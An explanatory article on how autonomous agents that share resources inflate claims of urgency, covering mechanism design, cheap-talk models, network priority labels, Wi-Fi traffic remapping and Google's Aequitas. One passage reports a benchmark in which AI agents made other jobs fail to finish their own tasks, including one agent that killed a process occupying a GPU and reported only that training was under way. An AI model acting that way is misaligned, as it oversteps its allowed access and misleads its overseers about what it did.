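# Inflated claims of urgency among autonomous agents that share resources

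## What does it mean to settle conflicts by declared urgency?

Settling conflicts by declared urgency means that autonomous agents sharing a scarce resource each state how badly they need it now, and a rule uses those statements to decide who goes first. Suppose two driverless cars reach a crossing without traffic lights at the same moment. One is taking a passenger to the airport with only minutes to spare, and the other is driving home empty. Anyone who knew this would let the car with the passenger go first, but sensors at the crossing detect only two cars at the same distance and speed.

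*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) uses such a crossing as one of three examples of the problem. The other two are two ride-hailing customers wanting the same driver and two internet companies wanting the same fast channel. In each case, the need changes from day to day, and only the agent knows how great it is. Many older coordination schemes assume a central coordinator who knows every agent's objectives. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which deals with power grids, points out that agents built on language models may not fully disclose their objectives. A designer who wants the resource to go where it matters most therefore has to ask the agents or guess.

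Some designers already ask agents to declare how urgent their needs are. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) puts a large language model in charge of a simulated crossing. The model reads what the leading car on each approach has declared, including its priority class (a label that helps decide how early it gets to go), and assigns the right of way. On a measure of how well vehicles got what they had declared, the system scored 86.2% at medium traffic, against 61.2% for the best method without a language model. This measure depends on the declarations being accurate.

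Computer clusters work in a similar way. Kubernetes is a widely used program for running jobs on many machines. According to its manual page *Pod Priority and Preemption*, users name a priority class for each job. The class stands for a number, and jobs with higher numbers go ahead in the queue and can push running jobs off a machine. The page warns that an untrustworthy user could give all their jobs the highest priority and crowd out everyone else's.

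### The terms

*Urgency* is how much an agent gains from getting the resource now. Only that agent knows it. If the airport car has urgency 9 and the empty car has urgency 1, going first is worth nine times as much to the airport car as to the empty car.

A *claim* is the level of urgency that an agent declares, true or not. The empty car can claim 1 or 9. *Urgency inflation* is claiming more urgency than one has in order to be first. In some proposals the claim is a bid. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, describes auctions at crossings in which each vehicle chooses its own bid to express its urgency. Other systems give vehicles less freedom. Mobilidata's *SREM* specifies the message that vehicles in Flanders send to request a green light. The message has a field for the importance of the request, but the road authority decides the value and can choose a different one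 for every traffic light.

A *mechanism* is the rule that turns claims into an allocation and sometimes into payments or penalties. For example, "the higher claim goes first, and a coin flip breaks ties" is a mechanism. Adding a fee for every claim of 9 would make it a different mechanism.

A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent gains by a false claim. This can hold in a strong or a weak sense, and *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) contains an example of each. In its one-off allocation, an honest report is at least as good for an agent as any lie, whatever the other agents report. Over many rounds, honesty is guaranteed to be the best an agent can do only if the others are honest too. Otherwise, an opponent might adjust its later reports to what it has seen, and an honest report today could do harm tomorrow. Honest opponents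 report their true values whatever happened before, so an agent can treat each round as a one-off allocation.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. For example, when everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left only loses. Everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the agents in it, and agents that declare their own urgency can settle into one in which they all claim the maximum.

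### What honest claims are worth

A small example shows how much it helps to know which agent's need is more urgent. Two agents want the same resource, and one of them gets it. Each agent's urgency is 9 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.75, independently of the other's.

If a coin toss decides who wins, urgency has no effect on the outcome, so the winner's average urgency is the same as the average for all agents, which is 9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 3.

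Now suppose somebody can see both urgencies and always serves the higher one. The winner has urgency 1 only if both agents do, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. In the remaining 0.4375 of meetings, an agent with urgency 9 wins. The average urgency served is 9 × 0.4375 + 1 × 0.5625 = 4.5.

| The two agents | Probability | Urgency served by a coin toss | Urgency served by choosing the more urgent |
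|---|---|---|---|
| Both 9 | 0.0625 | 9 | 9 |
| One 9, one 1 | 0.375 | 5 on average | 9 |
| Both 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 3 | 4.5 |

The whole difference of 1.5 comes from the mixed pairs, where the informed choice gains 4 over the coin, and 0.375 × 4 = 1.5. When both agents are in a hurry, or neither is, it makes no difference who goes first. Honest claims therefore add 1.5 per meeting here. Inflation removes that gain: once agents with urgency 1 also claim 9, a mixed pair looks like any other pair and the decision is back to the coin. Two agents bring 6 units of urgency to a meeting on average, of which the coin leaves 3 unserved and the informed choice leaves 1.5.

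Elokda and colleagues measure their own proposals against the same two benchmarks, a fair coin and an all-knowing planner that serves the most urgent agent. The planner's result should be read only as a ceiling on efficiency, partly because it treats an urgency of 9 in one agent as equal to a 9 in another. Elokda and colleagues caution that urgency in their model is better suited to comparing one agent's needs at different times than to comparing the needs of different agents.

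The planner also favours agents who are often in need. In one calculation, 90% of the agents were highly urgent a tenth of the time, and the other 10% were highly urgent half of the time. The planner gave the needier group the resource in 68% of that group's contests. People will disagree about whether this is fair. The question doesn't arise in the two-agent example, because both agents are equally likely to be in a hurry.

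### Rules that ignore claims

A designer can avoid lies altogether by not asking. Three rules of this kind are common.

The first is first come, first served. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, found that most research on crossings for driverless cars adopts it, on grounds of fairness. In an influential design by Dresner and Stone, a car approaching the crossing requests a reservation for a particular space and time. It sends data such as its size, speed, arrival time and intended turn, and the software at the crossing checks for collisions with earlier reservations. The importance of the trip does not affect the decision. In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, Vasirani and Ossowski (2014) aimed to change this by giving each slot to the driver who values it most instead of the one who asks first.

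If arrival times are unrelated to urgency, first come, first served averages 3 in the two-agent example, the same as the coin toss. It would do somewhat better if agents in a hurry tended to arrive earlier, and worse if agents with plenty of time booked far ahead.

Turn-taking spreads access most evenly. Elokda and colleagues cite the fishermen of Alanya, Turkey, who devised their own system for sharing the inshore fishery, as an example of how small communities manage this. In the formal version, the resource goes to whichever agent has won the smallest share of its past contests. This rule ignores when each agent needs the resource most. An agent's turn may come up on a quiet day and be over by the day of the flight, so the average is again 3. Turn-taking also needs a record of each agent's past contests against all opponents, and two cars that have never met don't have one unless somebody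 builds it.

A lottery works without keeping records or tracking time. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, imagine a random draw for a highway's priority lanes on a single day. The draw fills the lanes, so the operator sees no waste, but it ignores which drivers are pressed for time. They add that, in a one-off allocation, asking drivers how urgent their trips are would lead everyone to report the maximum. A lottery is also uneven over any limited period, since some agents will have a run of bad luck. In the 2022 paper's simulations, with 200 agents and 1,000 contests for each, the coin toss did poorly on both efficiency and fairness.

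All three rules are trivially truthful, because agents never report their urgency and so can't gain by lying about it. The rules also have an advantage over bidding. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* notes that when vehicles bid for a crossing, some vehicles' bids can keep others from ever winning, so the losers may wait indefinitely. Turn-taking prevents this.

A middle way is to estimate need from what the system can observe. The survey of crossings lists rules that favour the longest queue or certain types of vehicle. In *SAGA*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe a scheduler for AI agents on shared graphics processors that defines fairness by how long each agent's task should take to finish. They concede that the estimates may be inaccurate for kinds of agent the system has not profiled. Estimates based on observation are harder to manipulate than agents' claims, but they miss needs that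 do not show up in the data.

### What urgency inflation is not

Three other problems look much like urgency inflation, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An agent that asks for more of a resource than it needs makes a false claim about quantity, but it may still be honest about its urgency. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In its experiments, five coding agents, each with a private deadline, share one machine to run their programs. Before each round, an agent declares its preferred place in the queue, how long it wants the machine, and a bid in credits. A limit on the requested time stops any agent from taking the machine for the whole run. Bids and requested times do not always rise together. On the second of four tasks, agents close to their deadline bid 131 credits on average, compared with 39 for agents with time to spare, but asked for barely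 more time (78 seconds compared with 72).

An agent can also take the resource without asking anyone. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on 17 models tasks that needed something another job was already using. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the other job fail. One agent, instructed to start training a model, found the graphics processor occupied, killed the process using it, and reported only that training was under way. A mechanism that encourages honest claims doesn't help in such cases, because the agent makes no claim. Xie and colleagues call for tighter privileges, better isolation between tasks and safeguards that recognise conflicts. The distinction between claiming a resource and seizing it is less clear in a system like Kubernetes, where the scheduler itself evicts running jobs to make room for those of higher priority. An inflated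 claim there can do the same damage as a seizure without breaking any rules.

Honest misjudgement is the hardest case to distinguish from inflation. The Kubernetes documentation explains what administrators can do when someone gives a job a high priority by mistake and it displaces others unnecessarily. Kumar and colleagues found another form, which they call sunk-cost urgency, in which an agent argues that it must go first because its deadline has already passed, although the system will shut it down whatever the order. This occurred in 8% of negotiation rounds with the model GLM-5.2, and they treat it as irrational. Misjudgement differs from inflation in what the agent believes, which the claim does not reveal, since an agent can declare an urgency of 9 sincerely or dishonestly. A penalty that deters a liar may have little effect on an agent that has misread its own situation.

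Six kinds of remedy address urgency inflation itself. A system can accept urgent claims only from agents with the right credentials, or check claims and punish the false ones. It can charge for urgent service, or impose a burden other than payment. It can set a quota on urgent claims, or have agents bid with credits, which in some versions they earn by giving way.

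## What happens when claiming top priority costs nothing?

Every agent that wants the resource will claim top priority if claims carry no fee or penalty, nobody can check them, and the agents will never meet again. The claims then give no information about urgency, so the arbiter (the person or program that applies the rule) might as well choose at random. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) describes this outcome for a single allocation without payments.

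### The proof

An agent's expected gain from a claim is its urgency times the chance that the claim wins. Call the urgency u, and let P(9) and P(1) be the chances of winning with a claim of 9 and a claim of 1. Claiming 9 instead of 1 changes the expected gain by

u × P(9) − u × P(1) = u × (P(9) − P(1)).

An agent's urgency, u, affects how much it cares about winning the resource but not which claim it prefers. Since u is positive for any agent that wants the resource, raising its claim from 1 to 9 helps only if P(9), its chance of winning with a claim of 9, is larger than P(1). These chances are the same for a calm agent (urgency 1) and an urgent one (urgency 9), because an agent can't infer its opponent's urgency from its own. If P(9) is larger, both claim 9. If the system were designed to serve the lower claim first, both would claim 1.

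Now suppose the mechanism is truthful. A calm agent must not gain by claiming 9, so P(9) can't exceed P(1). An urgent agent must not gain by claiming 1, so P(1) can't exceed P(9). The two chances are therefore equal, and an agent's claim can't change its odds. A truthful mechanism may still favour one side, as the rule "the car on the right goes first" does.

If honesty has to be an agent's best choice whatever the other agent claims, then against each claim the other could make, the agent must have the same chance of winning whatever it claims itself. If honesty has to be best only when the other agent is honest, the agent's chance of winning needs to be the same only on average over the other's claims, so the rule can still react to particular pairs of claims as long as the reactions cancel out. In the running example, where the average urgency is 3, neither version serves more urgency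 on average than a coin toss. If one agent wins with chance p whatever its urgency, it adds p × 3 to the average urgency served and the other adds (1 − p) × 3, for a total of 3.

The same calculation applies to any equilibrium of any rule that always gives the resource to some agent, because agents make only the claims most likely to win. A scale from 1 to 1,000 would not help, and neither would asking for a written explanation if non-urgent agents can write persuasive ones as easily as urgent agents can.

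Blanchard and Jaillet note that reports can still show whether an agent's utility from the resource is positive, zero or negative. For example, a parked car has no reason to claim the crossing. The arbiter can therefore learn which cars want to cross, but not how urgently they need to.

### What a false claim is worth

Suppose the higher claim wins, a coin toss breaks ties, and the other agent is honest, claiming 1 with probability 0.75 and 9 with probability 0.25. An agent that claims 1 can win only if the other agent also claims 1 and the coin toss goes its way, so its chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. An agent that claims 9 beats every claim of 1 and wins half of its ties, so its chance is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

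The higher claim adds 0.5 to the chance of winning. That half is worth 0.5 to a calm agent and 4.5 to an urgent one. (It is a coincidence that 4.5 is also the average urgency served when everyone is honest.)

An agent gains as much by inflating its claim whether or not the other agent is honest. Against an agent that always claims 9, a claim of 1 never wins and a claim of 9 wins half the time, so the difference is again 0.5. Raising a claim turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth half a win. A calm agent therefore has a reason to inflate even if it trusts the others, and it has no reason to stop once everyone else inflates too. The table shows what each agent gains per meeting, averaged over its calm and urgent days.

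| Agent A | Agent B | A's average gain | B's average gain | Urgency served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Always claims 9 | Honest | 2.625 | 1.125 | 3.75 |
| Always claims 9 | Always claims 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains 0.375 per meeting by inflating its claim, whether or not its opponent is honest, but when both inflate, each gets 1.5 instead of the 2.25 it would get if both were honest. If only one inflates, together they lose half of what honest claims add over a coin toss.

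When all agents switch from honest to inflated claims, an urgent agent's chance of winning falls from 0.875 to 0.5, while a calm agent's rises from 0.375 to 0.5. If agents could commit to a policy before learning how urgent their day would be, they would all choose honesty. An agent that already knows its day is calm would prefer that everyone inflate their claims.

Pareto efficiency, the usual standard, does not measure this loss. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no change would help one agent without hurting another. Elokda and colleagues observe that every allocation in contests like these is Pareto-efficient, since taking the resource from the calm agent hurts that agent. To call the outcome worse, one has to add up urgencies across agents or across one agent's days.

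### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Every such game has what economists call a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to choose them carefully, and if the messages carry no information, the receiver is right to ignore them. In some games this is the only kind of equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the example of a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same action, whatever the facts. An agent that wants to go first is a sender of this kind.

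In a cheap talk model, unlike in a mechanism, the receiver cannot commit to a rule in advance. A crossing can commit by running a published program. Wolitzky notes that commitment generally makes more outcomes possible. It doesn't help in a single contest over priority, though, because the proof above holds even if the designer can commit to any rule.

Messages can be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. Suppose an agent needs some amount of machine time between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The operator wants to grant exactly what the agent needs, while the agent wants slightly more, by an amount b called the bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants. Exact reporting can't be an equilibrium, because if the operator believed the reports, the agent would gain by adding b to its need. But the agent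 can honestly say which of a few intervals its need falls in.

With b = 0.12 there are two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The operator grants the midpoint, either 0.13 or 0.63. An agent that needs exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages. Agents with smaller needs prefer 0.13 because it is closer to what they want, and agents with larger needs prefer 0.63 for the same reason. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so the number of intervals is at most −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. This gives seven intervals at b = 0.01 and two at b = 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards there is only one, so the message gives the operator no information about the agent's need.

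The intervals hold because an agent that exaggerates can get more than it wants. An agent with a small need does not want the grant meant for a large one. Exaggerating priority doesn't carry this risk, since an agent with urgency 1 is happy to be treated as if its urgency were 9.

Software does not always behave as this equilibrium predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the sender's position and told them the true state, their bias and the payoffs. The models mostly stated the truth plus their bias instead of naming an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt included the number of intervals,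 the newer reasoning models named a correct one in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could play the strategic game with that information.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) proved that a biased sender that learns by trial and error never settles on a fixed strategy. In their simulations, the sender used one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it kept shifting each message upwards, and the receiver kept adjusting. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This depends on a receiver who always knows what the sender's messages currently mean, which an arbiter that meets strangers does not know. In a contest for priority, even a well-informed arbiter cannot tell which claims are more urgent by discounting them if every claim is a 9.

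### Agents that care about each other

Interests also overlap when agents care about each other. Suppose each agent gives the other's gain a weight w, where w = 0 means complete selfishness and w = 1 means the other's gain counts as much as its own.

A calm agent with urgency 1 that falsely claims 9 raises its chance of winning by 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to it. The other agent's chance falls by the same amount, and since its urgency is unknown but averages 3, its expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the calm agent gives that loss a weight of w, lying is unattractive when 0.5 < 1.5w, or w > 1/3. This threshold is the calm agent's urgency divided by the average urgency. An urgent agent has no reason to understate its need unless w is above 3, so any weight between 1/3 and 1 makes both kinds of agent honest.

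Above the threshold, honesty is best whatever the other agent's habits, because a higher claim always moves half a chance from one agent to the other. This holds only if the agent doesn't know the other's urgency. A calm agent that knew the other was also calm would gain 0.5 by lying, and the other would lose only 0.5, so it would lie at any weight below 1. That lie would not reduce efficiency.

When there are more levels of urgency, agents that care about others make coarse claims, much like the intervals in the machine-time example. If agents can say only "urgent" or "not urgent", an agent says "urgent" when its urgency exceeds w times the average. At w = 1/2 and an average of 3, the threshold is 1.5, so an agent with urgency 2 makes the same claim as one with urgency 9.

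Biologists found the same condition while studying how young animals beg for food. In John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, a child is needy or healthy, and a parent decides whether to give up a resource. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version in which a healthy child gains b from the resource, the parent loses d, and the child weights the parent's loss by their relatedness, k. Their interests conflict when b > kd. If b is 0.5 and d is 1.5, this happens when k is below 1/3, the same threshold as before. In the running example, full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, would be honest, and first cousins, at 1/8, would not.

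Many biologists had used the game to argue that honest signals must be costly. Maynard Smith recalled that he had not thought about reliable free signals until they emerged from his own model. *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) showed that such signals are possible under very general conditions, which fits evidence that begging takes nestlings little energy. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* (2002), however, found that free signals are relatively uninformative, particularly between distant relatives.

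*Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (Dobzinski and Oren, 2021) models people who lie only if they gain more than α times what others lose, so a mechanism suits them if no lie gains that much. These people consider others only when tempted to lie for their own benefit, whereas an altruist might lie to help someone else. In the running example, the ratio of gain to loss, averaged over meetings, is 0.5 to 1.5, or 1/3 again, although Dobzinski and Oren apply their condition to each combination of urgencies separately. They cite a review of experiments in which people privately rolled a die and were paid by the number they reported. Participants took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. Dobzinski and Oren expect such restraint more within an organisation than between competing firms.

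For software agents, the weight is partly a design choice. A company that runs both cars at the crossing can set w = 1, so that each counts the other's delay as its own. The two then have the same goal and no reason to mislead each other. The company can also create rivals by accident if it rewards each agent only for meeting its own deadline.

Instructing an agent to care may not produce the intended weight. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 different profiles of what to value and estimated their actual priorities from their choices. The instructions broadly worked, but preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not consistently predict the models' behaviour in three games about shared resources and common risks. Estimates from one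 game did help predict behaviour in the others. An owner who wants to know whether its agents are above 1/3 should therefore observe how they behave when competing for something.

Agents that serve rival customers are a harder case. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues for agents that weigh others' welfare, and proves that some loss of welfare is unavoidable under any common mechanism when contracts can't distinguish all relevant future events. But somebody has to choose to deploy such agents, a point that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* makes about training and prompting for cooperation. It also reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas. In the running example, a customer whose agent is honest loses 0.375 per meeting, whatever the other customer's agent does, so each customer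 would do better with an agent that ignores the other's welfare.

### What the argument takes for granted

The proof fails if agents must give something up to make a claim. A calm agent would give up at most 0.5 to make the higher claim and an urgent agent up to 4.5, so if the claim required an amount between the two, only urgent agents would make it. The proof also relies on four less obvious conditions, and relaxing any of them can make claims informative again.

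When agents differ only in how much they want one resource, an agent gives up nothing by claiming top priority. With two resources, asking for one means giving up a chance at the other. Suppose each of two agents will get one resource, and each values one at 9 and the other at 1, with either preference equally likely. A random assignment gives each agent 5 on average. If the arbiter asks which resource each prefers and tosses a coin only when they agree, the average rises to 7. An agent that lied would reduce its own average to 3. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) examines a more general problem, in which the chances of getting each object take the place of payments. Even the best rule there falls short of full efficiency. Preferences between resources also don't show which agent is in the greater hurry overall.

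Another assumption is that nobody can check a claim. If an urgent passenger can show a boarding pass that is hard to forge, the arbiter can treat everyone without one as calm. *Verification Required* (2026) summarises the classic result: when evidence is easy to provide, withholding it looks suspicious, so the truth comes out. Checking claims afterwards can also work if liars are punished. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, compare the peacock's tail with the black bib that marks a dominant sparrow. The bib takes almost no energy to grow, but other sparrows can test its owner in a fight and punish a bluff. Honest signals can then require no sacrifice as long as lying is difficult or punished, which is the principle behind credentials and audits.

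The remaining two assumptions are that the agents meet only once and that nobody remembers what they claimed. If they meet repeatedly, an arbiter can reward or punish them through later allocations. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that the best mechanisms of this kind approach the ideal allocation as the number of rounds grows. These mechanisms do especially well when agents are often equally urgent, because the arbiter can then favour either one without losing efficiency. In the running example, the agents are equally urgent in 62.5% of meetings.

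Repeated meetings help little without some record, and even a record does not expose individual lies. Elokda and colleagues explain that an arbiter could compare how often an agent claims urgency with how often it should be urgent, provided that the same small group keeps meeting and the expected frequency is public. An honest agent in the running example would claim 9 about 25 times in 100 meetings, give or take 4, so 60 such claims would expose a liar but 30 could be chance. Keeping full histories is impractical in a large population of strangers. Quotas and circulating credits need much less information, because a running balance limits how often an agent can claim urgency without anyone having to work out which claims were false.

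## How have computer networks dealt with false priority labels?

Computer networks have mostly dealt with false priority labels by limiting how much traffic can travel under a high label. Few check whether a label is true, because only the sender has information about how soon its data must arrive. But a sender makes millions of priority claims to the same network, so the network can count them.

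### Labels and queues

Networks carry data in packets, and each packet starts with a header that holds the addresses and other instructions. RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol* (1981), the standard for version 4 of the protocol, sets aside three bits of this header for "precedence", which has eight levels from Routine (lowest) to Network Control (highest). Networks that offered precedence generally accepted only traffic above a certain level when they were busy. Three more bits let a sender ask for low delay, high throughput or high reliability, often at the expense of one of the others.

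Under the standard, a network concerned about misuse of the top two priority levels has to control access to them itself. Those levels were meant for messages that keep the networks running. The standard has no such rule for the six levels below, which ordinary senders would use.

The value of a label depends on the router, the machine that forwards packets. When packets arrive faster than the outgoing line can carry them, the router holds them in queues, one for each priority class. Under *strict priority*, it always sends from the highest queue that has a packet waiting. A higher label can never slow a packet down, so every sender gains by claiming the top class, whatever the others do. If enough senders claim it, the router stops sending packets from the lower queues.

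*Weighted fair queuing* guarantees each class a share of the line's capacity in proportion to its weight. On a line of 100 gigabits per second, weights of 8, 4 and 1 guarantee the three classes 61.5, 30.8 and 7.7 gigabits per second. Any share a class leaves unused goes to the others.

A high label loses its value under this rule when too many packets carry it. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Aequitas*, calculated the effect for two classes with weights of 4 and 1. In their example, traffic averages 80% of the line's capacity but arrives in bursts at 120%. High-class packets do not wait at all if they make up at most two thirds of the traffic. Beyond that, their longest wait grows, and at 80% it is the same as it would be if all packets shared a single queue. Above 80%, the lower class is faster. In general, a high class with φ times the weight of the low class is faster during an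 overload only while its share of the traffic is below φ/(φ + 1).

Under weighted fair queuing, unlike in the running example, the advantage of a high claim shrinks as more senders make it. That weakens the incentive to overclaim, but senders who choose whichever class is faster will still keep moving up until 80% of the traffic is in the high class and both classes are equally slow. At that point nobody gains by changing labels, and a packet's label has no connection with its urgency.

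### Checks at the edge

In 1998 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, introduced a design called *differentiated services*. It uses the same part of the header for a code that tells routers how to treat the packet, and it has the routers at the network's edge do the checking.

Suppose a company's contract allows it to send 10 megabits per second in the top class. The router at the edge of the network identifies the company's packets, measures how fast they arrive and passes up to 10 megabits per second with the label unchanged. It drops the excess, delays it or relabels it to a lower class. Routers further inside the network can then act on the label without identifying the sender.

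A stricter network ignores its customers' labels and writes its own. In *Mitigating Traffic Remapping Attacks in Autonomous Multihop Wireless Networks*, Konorski and Szott (2022) say that an obvious solution for a network with an administrator is to allow priority marking only at the edge and under a valid contract.

The edge router checks who is sending and how much, but not whether the packets are urgent, so the company can use its 10 megabits for backups if it likes. Still, because labelling more packets doesn't get more of them through, the company has a reason to save the label for the packets that matter most to it. Contracts settle in advance how its needs compare with those of other customers, often based on what each customer pays.

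### False labels on Wi-Fi

An ad hoc Wi-Fi network has no edge and no administrator. Its devices send data directly to each other over one shared radio channel, and if two transmit at once, their signals collide. According to *Wi-Fi* (2025), a survey of the technology, a 2005 amendment to the standard sorted traffic into four classes: voice, video, best effort and background.

The class determines how long a device waits before it transmits. Once the channel is quiet, each device waits a fixed number of short time slots plus a random number more. *Traffic Remapping Attacks in Ad Hoc Networks* (Szott and Konorski, 2018) lists typical settings. A device with voice traffic waits 2 slots plus a random number from 0 to 7, for an average of 5.5 in total. One with best-effort traffic waits 3 slots plus a random number from 0 to 31, for an average of 18.5. The voice device may also keep the channel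 for up to 3 milliseconds, while the best-effort device may send only one frame (the unit in which Wi-Fi transmits data).

Konorski and Szott use the term *traffic remapping attack* for a device putting its traffic in the wrong class to gain priority. The label in the packet header determines the Wi-Fi class, and a user can rewrite that label with ordinary software such as Linux's iptables. The attack requires no tampering with the wireless card, and every transmission follows the protocol. To detect it, another device has to determine whether a packet labeled as voice really contains speech. Inspecting the contents of packets takes a lot of processing and may fail if they are encrypted, although some newer methods can classify traffic by packet lengths.

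Most of the evidence on what the attack achieves comes from models and simulations by these two researchers. In *Credibility of Threats to Jam Anonymous Traffic Remapping Attacks in Ad Hoc WLANs* (2017), they modelled devices that share one channel and always have data to send. They plotted the attacker's throughput as a multiple of what it would get by behaving honestly, on a scale from 2 to 20.

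The gains from false labels are less dependable when devices forward each other's traffic. Szott and Konorski (2017), in *Selfish Attacks in Two-hop IEEE 802.11 Relay Networks*, simulated a device, A, that connects its neighbour, B, to a public hotspot. A has best-effort traffic of its own, and B has voice traffic. When A labelled its own uploads as voice, they went almost as fast as B's had when A labelled its traffic correctly. A gained more by demoting B's packets to best effort. Most of the attacks reduced B's throughput by 30% to 50%, and promoting A's traffic while demoting B's reduced it by 90%. Only that combined attack raised B's delay above 100 milliseconds, the recommended limit for voice. For downloads, promoting its own traffic gained A only 3% to 5%, because it could relabel only its acknowledgements of the data it received.

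A false label can even hurt the device that uses it. In the 2018 simulations, promoting traffic hurt the attacker on routes of four or more hops, because its packets competed with one another at each device. Konorski and Szott (2019), in *REST*, studied a network of ten devices that could promote their own traffic and demote everyone else's. When all ten did so, five of them ended up worse off than if all had been honest. When only four did so, one of the four made its own service worse.

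The prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to such a network, although it fits the running example exactly. A rule of thumb based on it, that attackers gain when they are few and lose when they are many, correctly predicted which devices would suffer only 49% to 54% of the time. A model that counted the streams competing at each device was right 76% of the time.

The voice class also loses its advantage when it is crowded. Two voice devices choosing from eight waiting times pick the same one an eighth of the time, compared with once in 32 for two best-effort devices choosing from 32. According to *Wi-Fi*, the classes work well when high-priority traffic is sparse, but under heavy load such traffic may do better in a lower class. A planned version of the standard will give some voice traffic a further head start. This should help real calls but, like adding more levels of urgency, it won't make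 devices label their traffic more truthfully.

In networks with no administrator, honest devices have to punish cheats themselves. Konorski and Szott's *Discouraging Traffic Remapping Attacks in Local Ad Hoc Networks* (2014) proposes a scheme in which devices getting poor service attach a complaint to their packets. If the attack continues, they inspect the traffic and jam the suspect's transmissions. Jamming uses battery power, so an attacker might doubt that they would carry out the threat. The 2017 model treats the dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side decides how long to hold out. In equilibrium, the attacker does no better on average than if it had been honest, and the defender does no worse than if it had tolerated the attack. The scheme requires all the devices to be within range of each other, and the proof assumes that each side can work out what the other stands to gain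 or lose.

Punishing an attacker is harder when it also relays other devices' traffic. If device B reaches a hotspot through attacker A, banning A disconnects B as well. Szott and Konorski had the hotspot withhold some of its acknowledgements of A's packets, but in some cases A's throughput increased. Slowing A's traffic directly worked much better, and the effect was almost proportional to the penalty.

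### The race to the top at Google

Priority labels drifted upwards even in Google's data centres, where one company owns every machine and outright cheating is less of a concern. Programs there communicate mainly through *remote procedure calls*, in which one program sends another a request and waits for the reply. Zhang and colleagues sort these calls into three kinds. Performance-critical calls often have a user waiting, non-critical calls move bulk data, and best-effort calls do background work such as backups. The network has three matching classes, which it serves by weighted fair queuing.

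Before Aequitas, developers usually chose one priority class for a whole application. In a survey of live traffic, 17.3% of performance-critical calls travelled below the highest class, while 54.5% of best-effort calls travelled in a higher class than they needed. (The percentages in the accompanying chart add up to 53.5%.) The labels on those critical calls understated their urgency, which is the opposite of inflation. Even honest developers will mislabel some calls if they give a single label to an application whose calls differ in urgency.

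Overloads then pushed the labels up. Google builds its networks with less capacity than all applications could use at once, because demand sometimes reaches eight times the average and building for the peak would be too expensive. Applications that missed their latency targets (limits on how long calls should take) during an overload were often granted a higher class. Zhang and colleagues call this a race to the top, and their records show traffic moving into higher classes over time. *Learnings from Deploying Network QoS Alignment to Application Priorities for Storage Services* (Buckley, Pazhooheshy and colleagues, 2025) adds that these decisions often took no account of how full the higher classes already were. Every team caught in the same overload could honestly show that it had suffered.

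### How Aequitas works

In its first phase, Aequitas gives each call the network class that matches the call's own priority, instead of choosing one class for the whole application. The second phase limits how many calls can use the upper two classes.

The operator sets a latency target for each of these classes. For example, 99.9% of calls in the top class should spend no more than 15 microseconds in the network. The target allows larger calls proportionally more time. The sending machine measures how long each call takes and keeps an admission probability for each destination and class, which starts at 1.

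When a program issues a critical call, the machine draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the admission probability, the call travels in the top class. Otherwise it travels in the lowest class, and the program receives notice of the downgrade. The program can then request the top class only for its most important calls.

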